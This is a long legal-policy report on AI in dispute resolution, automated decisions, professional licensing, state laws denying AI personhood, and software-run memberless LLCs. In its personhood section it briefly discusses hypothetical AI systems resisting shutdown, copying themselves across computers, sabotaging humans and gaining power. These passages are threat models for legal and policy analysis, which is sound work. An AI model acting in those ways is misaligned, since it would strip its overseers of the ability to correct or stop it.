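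The US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 has no rule requiring arbitrators to be human. In *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), law professor Amy Schmitz says the Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Companies could argue that this includes an agreement to let software decide. Schmitz questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

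John LaPaglia's dispute with Valve, the video game company, was different because he had not agreed to an AI decision. An arbitrator ruled for Valve in January 2025, 15 days after the final written arguments and just after the holidays. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, LaPaglia argued in a petition to a federal court in California that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role to Artificial Intelligence". He pointed out that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish the award before a trip.

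LaPaglia also cited statements in the award that nobody had made in the arbitration, such as a claim that the game platform Roblox offers horror content. His lawyer's law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether AI wrote the paragraph containing that claim, and it answered that the style suggested so. This is poor evidence because chatbots cannot reliably detect AI writing. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned the same side's lawyer for citing cases that AI had made up, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025).

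LaPaglia's best legal argument relied on a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit threw out an arbitration award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel. He argued that handing a decision to software should have the same result. The court never considered this, because it dismissed the case in December 2025 for falling short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal claim. He might have struggled anyway, because US courts can set aside an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a made-up citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

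A Canadian court accepted a similar argument in 2026. A care home and the association representing it had claimed about C$1.2 million from Santé Québec, the public health authority. The arbitrator rejected the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline to give notice of the disagreement. The claimants then showed that the award relied on sources that did not exist. The case numbers it cited led to decisions on unrelated subjects, and nobody could find an article it quoted.

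The Quebec Superior Court (2026) could not set aside the arbitrator's award for an error of law, however serious, but could do so if the arbitrator had departed significantly from the procedure the parties had agreed on. The judge reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret from outsiders. Writing the reasons matters too, because decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator may use research assistants, clerks or translation tools, but must remain responsible for the text.

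The made-up sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, so the judge found that he had in effect delegated his authority. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that the parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, and that this was apparently the first time a state court had set aside an AI-drafted award. The claimants won a new decision by a human, but the judge did not rule that they were owed money. They may still lose, because the judge noted that Quebec's appeal court had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

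The case also depended on the software's errors. If it had cited real cases accurately, the arbitrator could have delegated just as much and the claimants would probably never have known. Better AI systems may make this kind of delegation harder to prove.

### An AI draft with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration services, uses AI to draft awards. It launched its "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it.

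The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties submit their claims and evidence and check that the AI system has summarised them correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award. The parties do not see the draft, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed.

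In the AAA's early tests, costs fell by at least 35 per cent and cases ended 20 to 25 per cent sooner. Bloomberg Government reported a larger drop in case length, from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be at least 40 per cent. Neither figure measures how much of the saving comes from arbitrators spending less time on each case.

This process would satisfy a rule like the French one, since the arbitrator is a natural person. It is harder to reconcile with the Quebec judge's view that writing out the reasons for a decision tests it, because the software writes the first version. But the Quebec ruling protected the procedure the parties had chosen, and the AAA's customers have chosen this process.

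California's governor signed a stricter law on 30 September. It bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the official summary in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that an earlier version of the bill would make the AAA's tool "virtually unusable" in California. The AAA could answer that its human arbitrators make every decision and that the software only prepares analysis, but the law's phrase "any part" leaves little room for that argument.

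The consequences of breaking the ban are less clear than the ban itself. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations* (2026) pointed out that the bill specified no penalty for arbitrators when it was before the state Senate. A losing party could argue that an arbitrator who broke the rule had exceeded their powers and ask a court to set the award aside. The act also requires a complaints procedure for arbitration providers that choose to get State Bar certification, which the State Bar can revoke.

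Federal law might override the ban. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes. A court would have to decide whether using AI is one of those attributes or whether having a human decision-maker is.

### Whether an official decision needs a human mind

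Government agencies make far more decisions than courts do, and computers have produced many of them for decades. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter counted as a decision.

Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum, including interest. An officer entered some details into a system for producing standard letters, and it generated a letter offering to accept a lump sum, including interest, if Pintarich paid by a certain date. He borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then demanded the interest, explaining that the letter was a mistake.

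Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had never concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so there was no decision to waive it, and Pintarich still owed the money. Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automation, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that any reader would take as its decision.

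Here the requirement of a human mind, often defended as a protection for citizens, worked in the agency's favour. It can also make a bad outcome harder to challenge, because someone whose application a computer has refused may have no decision for a court to review, and may first have to demand one.

The Australian parliament can avoid this result by statute, and has done so in some areas. The Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own. Unlike the rules in *Meridian*, this attribution rule does not start with a human act.

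Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a law authorises it and the agency has no discretion and no room for judgment in applying the legal criteria. Separate provisions cover tax and social security. German tax offices can assess a simple tax return without any official reading it, but the return goes to a human official if the taxpayer writes an explanation in the free-text field provided for this purpose.

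Suppose a German city grants parking permits to everyone who lives in a particular street. If a law authorises it, software can check an applicant's address against the population register and refuse a permit. If the city may also grant permits to non-residents in cases of hardship, it cannot leave those decisions entirely to software, even if the software would be more consistent. A person has to consider, for example, whether a nurse who visits a sick patient there every night qualifies.

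A city that did so would have made an unlawful decision, but generally not a void one. The refusal stands until the applicant objects or sues in time, and a court can then annul it and have the city decide again. German law thus treats an automated refusal as a decision that the applicant can challenge, whereas under the *Pintarich* approach the applicant may first have to argue about whether a decision was made at all.

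Canadian immigration officers use a program called Chinook, which displays information about visa applicants in a spreadsheet. Refused applicants argued in the Federal Court that using it was unfair. The court rejected the challenges because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. The Quebec Superior Court gave this explanation when it distinguished the challenges from a case about an arbitrator. The immigration department says that Chinook contains no AI and does not assess applications. A tool that recommended refusals would be harder to defend, even if an officer formally approved each one.

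### Scores that people follow

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as public bodies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan does. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to.

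Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaches the article up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the person can claim compensation for harm.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to create, which is that an employee can always approve what the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency, which calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

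The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. It reasoned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of their score, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions, and the Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether German law supplied a valid one. The judgment does not set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. A bank would clearly meet it if its staff refused every applicant below a certain score, but might not if they also looked at income and sometimes overruled the score. The answer could depend on how often they overruled it. Unlike most other rules in this area, the judgment gives more weight to the score's actual influence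 than to who formally made the decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may use them.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that California's SB 947, signed by the governor on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and that no other US state has such a ban. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human "corroborate" its output, then tell the worker about the system and, on request, describe the data it used. Involving a human does not end the employer's duties, as it might under a rule that covered only fully automated decisions.

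### Doctors, nurses and lawyers

Professional licensing laws protect both a profession's title and its work. A ban on calling software a nurse does not stop a hospital from using it for tasks that nurses used to do.

Delaware's *House Bill No. 191* (2026), which took effect on 23 April, mainly restricts licences and titles. It bars a "nonhuman entity, including an agent powered by artificial intelligence" from being licensed as a nurse or physician assistant, being certified to practise medicine, or using titles such as "nurse", "physician" or "Dr."

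Under the bill, a Delaware clinic can still have software read scans, suggest diagnoses and draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign. As before, general rules against practising medicine without a licence would limit what the software could do without a doctor. The bill's sponsor, Cindy Romer, said that it "does not ban AI in healthcare" and was meant to ensure that patients know who is treating them and who is accountable. Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026) overstated the bill's scope by describing it as preventing AI from providing healthcare services.

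Delaware's act sets no penalty, and it directs the ban on titles at the "nonhuman entity", which cannot pay a fine if it is a program. The state would have to use its existing licensing or consumer laws against a company that called its chatbot a doctor. Oregon has also barred nonhuman entities from using nursing titles. A 2025 California law, AB 489, avoids the problem of whom to punish by applying the state's restrictions on health-care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, and it counts each prohibited use as a separate violation.

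An Illinois law of August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy in the state through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or talk to clients as a therapist would. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation. The law applies to a product that provides therapy even if the company calls it a "wellness coach".

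Utah, by contrast, allowed a company called Doctronic in January 2026 to test an AI system that renews certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The test runs under a state programme that relaxes rules for experiments. The system does part of a doctor's work without a medical licence or a doctor's title.

According to Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), another law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 ensures that doctors and other licensed providers can use their own professional judgment when AI tools are part of a patient's care. Without this protection, a hospital could keep a doctor in charge on paper while pressing them to follow the software. Doctors still have to be willing to disagree with the software.

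California's SB 574, which restricts arbitrators, also provides that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Lawyers may use AI for assistance, but they must take reasonable steps to check what it produces, keep confidential information out of systems that outsiders can access, and disclose its use in any document they submit to a court. The governor's office describes the act as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over" core work such as drafting briefs. The act does not include the word "fully" or define "delegate", so the boundary between assistance and delegation is uncertain.

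The rule on citations is easier to enforce. The lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, and a court can order a lawyer or law firm that breaks the rule to pay a penalty. An opponent who seeks the penalty must first give the lawyer 21 days to correct or withdraw the document. A lawyer who lets an AI system write an entire brief and then checks each citation has obeyed this rule but may still have delegated the practice of law. The State Bar could discipline the lawyer for that, but it would need to find out how the brief was written, and people have little reason to ask when the citations are accurate.

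## State laws that deny AI legal personhood

Exclusion laws deny AI systems legal personhood altogether, whereas rules such as Delaware's act on nursing titles keep them out of one profession at a time. Idaho passed the first exclusion law in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted bills in 12 states by September, and no fifth state appears to have passed one since.

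### The four laws in force

The earliest of these laws had little to do with AI. Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that Tammy Nichols, the Idaho representative who sponsored the first, had heard from the agriculture industry, which feared that personhood for animals would hurt its business. Nichols also told colleagues about an orangutan that had supposedly kept its legal personhood when it moved to Florida from abroad, and about a planned Texas brothel whose robots would have had workers' rights. When someone asked whether anybody was seeking such rights in Idaho, she said no and called the bill "proactive". Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, talked about a river, an elephant and dairy cows.

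Nichols's first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have covered humans and companies. The version that passed covers only "nonhuman" animals and preserves the status of companies. North Dakota's first draft listed corporations and government bodies among the things that could not have personhood, but the legislature replaced it with a new definition.

Two of the four laws, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) and the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), prohibit legal personhood for AI. The other two, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) and Tennessee's act, which FastDemocracy's *HB 849* summarises, only change the definition of "person" in the state's statutes.

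| State | Operative words | What they govern |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood" | Any grant of personhood in the state |
| North Dakota | "Person" "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" | The meaning of "person" in statutes |
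| Utah | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and ten other categories | Courts, the legislature, agencies and local governments |
| Tennessee | "Person" does not include AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" | The meaning of "person" in statutes |

Utah's law is the strictest. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, so a Utah court could not give an AI system even the limited status of a company. The ban also covers the legislature, which can override it by passing another law.

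A definition is weaker than a ban. In the version of the code that CounselStack publishes, North Dakota's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires". It does not directly govern judge-made rules. AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood, but that overstates the North Dakota and Tennessee laws.

Tennessee's law was the first of the four to concern only AI. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gave AI chief executives and chatbots on ballots as reasons for the bill, but the act contains no rule on who may run a company or stand for election. It would not have kept Victor Miller off a ballot, because the candidate was Miller, not his chatbot. An amendment removed the bill's original definitions of "life" and "natural person" (Legilist, *SB 837*), and the House passed the amended bill 93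 to 2.

### The Ohio and Missouri bills, clause by clause

Newer bills list specific things AI systems cannot be or do. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced, and the Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 859* share most of their wording. Both define AI as any system that can simulate humanlike functions such as problem solving, including by "rules-based logic", a definition that arguably covers ordinary tax software.

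Both bills declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes of state law and forbid anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. This would change little at first, since a legal person does not have to be conscious and AI systems do not currently have legal rights. It could matter later if a court or agency wanted to protect AI systems from mistreatment, as cruelty laws protect animals.

The marriage clause voids any union between an AI system and a human or between two AI systems. Claggett has said he worries less about wedding ceremonies than about AI systems making the financial and medical decisions that often fall to a spouse.

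The clause on company posts is wider than Delaware's rule, which covers only directors. AI systems may not "be designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role", and any purported appointment is void. The words "serve as" might cover the pricing system in the garden shop described earlier, which does part of a manager's job without the title. But the only stated consequence is that the appointment is void, which would not affect a shop that never appointed its software.

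Neither bill addresses actions that a wrongly appointed AI system has already taken. If an Ohio bakery named an AI system as its manager and the system ordered flour, the appointment would be void, but the bakery would probably still have to pay for the flour, because the order would count as the bakery's own under the rules on electronic agents.

AI systems also could not own or hold title to property. Under Ohio's bill, assets that a system generates or manages belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator may be three different companies, and the bill does not rank them. Read literally, the clause would also give a pension fund's shares to an investment firm whose AI managed them, because the firm operates the AI. A court would surely avoid that reading, but the wording leaves room to argue for it.

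The clause on harm would probably have the largest practical effect. It makes any harm an AI system causes, directly or indirectly, the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", even if someone misused the system. Developers and manufacturers are liable for defects. Taken alone, the clause seems to make owners and users liable however careful they were. But the next section of Ohio's bill provides that failing to supervise an AI system "may constitute negligence", which would hardly matter if they were liable regardless of care. Courts would have to decide which reading to adopt.

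The "owner" in these clauses can be a company, although sponsors describe them as keeping humans responsible. If a farming company's driverless tractor sprays weedkiller on a neighbour's vines, the company is responsible, and no human has to pay anything. Under either bill, calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse its owner.

The two bills differ on when a victim can hold a company's owners liable. Shareholders normally do not owe a company's debts, but courts sometimes make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil. Missouri's bill lets courts do this when an AI system causes significant harm and one of three things is true: somebody deliberately left a subsidiary with too little money, used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or controlled the AI while sheltering behind layers of companies. Ohio's bill requires the victim to prove at least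 one of the same three grounds before a parent company is liable under the doctrine, so it could protect parent companies in cases where Missouri's would leave the court free to decide.

### Where the bills stand

None of these broader bills has become law. Missouri's would have applied to AI systems in use from 28 August 2026, but the legislature did not pass it before the session ended. Its House companion, *HB 1769*, also failed, as did a similar bill in 2025. Ohio bills lapse if they have not passed when the current legislature's term ends. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that lawmakers were unlikely to pass AI rules before their December deadline, so HB 469 will probably lapse.

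Oklahoma's House approved HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. According to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), the state passed hardly any AI rules this year, after the president told states not to stifle the technology. The bill's sponsor, Representative Maynard, hopes to revive some of his AI proposals. Wisconsin's AB 959, which would also have barred AI systems from marrying or holding rights, did not pass.

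Kentucky's proposal is the newest. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, was introducing the bill, which would also stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes its target as people who use AI to carry out a crime. Republicans sponsored the Idaho and Utah laws, and Camuel's bill suggests that denying AI personhood can also appeal to legislators who do not share those sponsors' concerns about nature and animals.

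### What the laws change, and what they miss

AI systems had no legal personhood in these states before the laws passed, so no existing status was taken away. According to AI Frontiers, the laws mainly affect judges, who can develop law in American courts when no statute settles a question.

A bankrupt firm might leave behind a trading program that still controls an account and is losing other people's money. A creditor could ask a judge to treat the program as a defendant, much as maritime law lets claimants sue a ship. A bold judge could try this in a state without a law denying AI legal personhood. Utah's law rules it out, but a Utah judge could still order the exchange holding the account to freeze it, which would probably help the creditor more.

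Judges were unlikely to grant AI systems legal personhood. Liebman found that US courts have consistently refused to recognise animals as persons, and that judges in those cases often say the question belongs to legislatures. The Utah and Idaho legislatures have now passed laws denying AI personhood.

The *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed by the animal-rights group Nonhuman Rights Project, asks a Utah court to strike down the state's law as vague and unconstitutional, partly on the ground that it violates the separation of powers between legislature and courts. If the group wins, the decision could also remove the ban for AI. State law has no effect on who counts as an inventor or author, because those are questions of federal law.

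The larger gap in these laws is that a company keeps its rights even if its directors let software decide how to use them. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies, and North Dakota's code includes corporations and limited liability companies in its definition of a person. Liebman notes that the legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates. Legislators could reply that the two rules are compatible, because the company is the person and the software is its tool. That reply is consistent, but it means the law does not limit what the software controls.

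Ohio's clause on company posts would close part of this gap by barring companies from naming software as their manager. A company could still name a human who approved whatever the software decided.

### A company from another state

The clause in Ohio's HB 469 covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" and is not limited to entities formed in Ohio. A 2026 Delaware bill would allow companies to have an AI agent as manager. If both bills became law and one of these Delaware companies rented a warehouse in Columbus, the landlord might wonder whether the company legally had a manager.

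American courts usually apply the *internal affairs doctrine*, under which the law of the state that chartered a company governs the relations among the company, its managers and its owners. Delaware law would therefore ordinarily decide who validly holds the post of manager in a Delaware company. The wording of Ohio's bill gives some support for that result. Its clause on company posts lacks the phrase "notwithstanding any other law to the contrary", which appears in its clause on sentience, and so does not clearly displace the usual rule. The US Supreme Court also held in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that Illinois had no interest in regulating the internal affairs of companies chartered elsewhere. An Ohio court would probably read the clause on company posts as covering only Ohio companies.

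If it did not, the Delaware company would still exist, because Ohio cannot dissolve it. But the company might use the clause to escape a lease with a local landlord, arguing that its AI manager's appointment was void in Ohio and that nobody had authority to sign. A judge would have good reasons to reject this argument, such as the rule that a company must answer for authority it appeared to give, but the landlord would have to go to court to find out.

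Ohio has a stronger legal basis for regulating what outside companies do in the state. If the warehouse's robots injured a delivery driver, the bill's clause on harm would apply much as Ohio's other injury law does. The responsible "owner" would be the Delaware company. If it had little money, the driver would need to prove one of the three grounds for pursuing whoever was behind it.

### Accountability, power and religion

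Supporters of these laws mainly worry that companies will blame their software for harm. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop them shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem. Legal personhood would make this easier, because a haulage firm could set up its routing system as a separate legal person with no assets, then tell accident victims to sue it. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that legal experts share this concern.

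The danger is real, but companies can already put risky operations in a subsidiary with little money. The four laws in force don't prevent this and contain no rule on who pays for harm. Missouri's liability and corporate-veil clauses would help victims much more than its declaration that AI is not a person, and a legislature could pass those clauses without it.

Another concern is that AI systems could gain too much power. If they could own property and control companies, a capable one might grow rich at everyone else's expense. If they could vote, a company could gain votes by running more copies. AI Frontiers acknowledges these risks but prefers narrow bans, such as on voting or holding bank accounts, and points out that a sufficiently powerful system might gain wealth without legal status. A supporter of exclusion could answer that a general ban is simpler, and that legislators may not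 think of every right worth withholding.

Some experts fear that rights would make a dangerous system harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, attribute this view to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Alexander and Simon reply that even human rights can give way to public safety if the procedure is fair. Even if a future AI system had human rights, a court could therefore allow a reversible suspension, which stores the system and its current state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The authors do not favour such rights for today's language models or argue for building systems that would deserve them.

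The legal reasoning is plausible, but in practice a system that is copying itself to other computers may keep spreading before a court can hold a hearing. Courts let officials act first in an emergency and review the action afterwards, for example when police detain someone. A similar rule could work here if officials could act within minutes.

Several sponsors give religious reasons. Claggett has cited *imago Dei*, the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and told reporters that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. In Tennessee, Senator Mark Pody wanted to separate AI from "God-created life". In *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, Terjesen and Ryall (2026) base the distinction on philosophy, law and common sense.

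The doctrine may explain why AI should not have human rights, but it does not settle whether AI should have legal personhood, which these states give to corporations. Senator Michelle Stennett raised this inconsistency in Idaho, and Nichols answered only that her bill would not affect corporations. A better answer would be that a corporation is a way for humans to act together, and software is not.

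*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the *California Law Review*, raises another inconsistency. States that deny personhood to AI have also granted it to embryos, sometimes because embryos could become people. Some forecasters expect AI to develop human characteristics too. This objection works against arguments based on potential, but not against Claggett's view that an embryo is already human and a machine never will be.

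### Whether the laws are premature

Rost objects that the laws have no expiry date and no provision for scientific review. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some kind of inner experience within a decade. He does not think any current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. He suggests that such a law should either expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or require them to reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies, which advises the US government on science, reports that the evidence has changed.

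A later legislature can repeal these laws by an ordinary vote, so Rost overstates the problem when he writes that they close the question permanently. But somebody has to ask for repeal, and AI systems cannot vote. An expiry date would force legislators to revisit the question, and people worried about liability would lose little because the ban would stay in force until then.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein raise an objection that does not depend on consciousness. They argue that some private-law rights for AI systems, such as owning property, making contracts and suing for harm, would make humans safer. Their argument concerns future systems that can pursue their own goals and whose goals conflict with ours.

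The reasoning uses a simple game in which humans and such a system can either leave each other alone or attack, humans by shutting the system down and the system by sabotage. In this example, mutual peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5, being attacked while peaceful is worth 0, and mutual attack is worth 1. Each side does better by attacking whether the other is peaceful (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0), even though both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

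Trade can make peace more valuable to both sides. Suppose the system can do paid work, and each side gains another 1 for every year the arrangement lasts. If both expect it to last more than two years, peace is worth more than 5 to each, and neither gains by striking a peaceful partner. Such trade requires legal rights, because the system has no reason to work for payment if its owner can take the money back, as Ohio's property clause would allow.

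Even with trade, striking is the best response to an opponent who is about to strike, so peace depends on each side trusting the other. A system that could take everything it wanted would gain little from trade. Money also helps an AI system build up power, which is what supporters of exclusion fear. Salib and Goldstein can reply that a hostile system without rights is dangerous too, and has less to lose. Alexander and Simon think economic rights may not secure a system's cooperation when its existence is at stake, and that only the stronger rights of a natural person might then do so.

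AI Frontiers considers it unclear whether legal incentives would change how AI systems behave, but suggests that researchers could test this without making the systems legal persons. The exclusion laws do not stop software from running a company, so researchers could observe whether an AI system that controls a company's money behaves better when fines would reduce that money.

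## Companies that no human manages under existing law

Exclusion laws do not change the legal status of companies, so software that controlled a company could in effect own property and sign contracts through it. A Delaware corporation is badly suited to this because its directors must be human. A *limited liability company* (LLC) is better suited, and some lawyers think American law already lets one operate with no humans in it.

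### Running a company by contract

An LLC is an American business form that generally protects its owners, called members, from its debts. It does not need a board, and its members write most of its internal rules in a contract, the *operating agreement*. They either run the company themselves or choose managers to do it. The state usually receives only a certificate with basic details such as the company's name and address, and the operating agreement stays private.

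The rule that corporate directors must be natural persons does not apply to an LLC's managers. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, explains that legal persons may manage firms that are not corporations, so one company can manage another. Software cannot be a manager because it is not a legal person.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks software can direct a company without holding a formal post, because the operating agreement can provide that the company will do whatever the software determines. Contracts often depend on outside facts in this way. A farming company's agreement, for example, might require it to sell its grain once the price on a named exchange passes a certain figure. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern argued more generally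 that a binding agreement can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm that people can observe.

### Bayern's company without members

Bayern's interest in the subject began with Bitcoin, which lets a program receive and spend money without a bank account. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) imagines software that runs a network of vending machines, pays people to restock them and checks that they have done so. Such a program could trade but, unlike an LLC, could not own the machines or sue a supplier.

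Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it runs on, to the company.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The company now has no owners, and nobody inside it can overrule the software. It can still buy, sell, sue and be sued like any other LLC. The software doesn't need to be sophisticated, and Bayern's examples include a program that brokers cloud computing. The company does need some way to respond to lawsuits, because it can lose by default if it ignores one. The founder could arrange this in advance by hiring a lawyer with the power to defend the company but not to run it.

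Hardly anyone disputes that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own software. The second step is more open to challenge. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that a contract deferring to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary. The main dispute is over the fourth step.

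### When the last member leaves

An LLC can lose its last member for ordinary reasons. In Bayern's example, a family company passes to the surviving parent when one parent dies. When the second parent dies, the children have 30 days to decide whether to join, and the company may have no members during that time. Statutes allow such gaps, but their terms differ.

| Law | What happens when no member remains | What the operating agreement can change |
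|---|---|---|
| Uniform LLC act | The company dissolves after 90 consecutive days, unless a new member joins first | Apparently the whole rule |
| Delaware | The company dissolves unless a member joins within 90 days | The length of the period |
| New York | The company dissolves unless a member joins within 180 days | The length of the period |
| Virginia | The statute sets no default deadline for finding a new member | There is no deadline to change |

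Bayern's argument is strongest under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change. It includes the rules on dissolution by a court or the state, but not the 90-day rule, and the official comment confirms that the other causes of dissolution are only defaults. An agreement could therefore apparently cancel the 90-day deadline and let the company continue indefinitely without members. Bayern acknowledged in 2014 that the drafters might have overlooked this possibility.

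A founder who leaves a company formed under the uniform act keeps any right to receive its payouts, and the people who hold most of those rights can consent to a new member during the 90 days. A founder who wanted an ownerless company would have to give up those rights too.

The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* is less permissive. To avoid dissolution under section 18-801, somebody must join within 90 days of the last member's departure "or such other period" as the agreement provides, and the new membership counts from the day the last member left. An agreement might specify 500 years. If the founder then left in 2027 and somebody joined in 2400, the company would never have dissolved, but if nobody had joined by 2527, it would have dissolved in 2027. Read literally, the section would leave the company's status uncertain for up to five centuries, and a Delaware judge might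 well refuse to read it that way.

*Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) uses New York's rule as an example, but that rule has the same weakness. It also lets the agreement set another period, but a longer period only extends the wait for a member.

As a fallback, Bayern argues that an LLC still exists after dissolution while it *winds up*, which means paying its debts and selling what it owns. Winding up may take years, during which the company can file and defend lawsuits and someone who is not a member can be in charge. This argument has limited value because the uniform act lets a dissolved company continue only to wind up. Bayern's cloud-computing broker could finish its existing contracts and sell its equipment, but could not properly keep signing up customers.

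It is less clear who would make the company stop. In Delaware, the Court of Chancery can dissolve an LLC that can no longer work as its agreement intended, but only on an application "by or for a member or manager". A memberless company that follows software might have no manager either. The state could still, for example, dissolve a company that stopped filing its reports, but a program can file reports and pay fees on time.

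### Scherer's objections

Matthew Scherer is the most persistent critic of this construction, and his main article on it is *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, citing the statutes' definitions and vocabulary as support.

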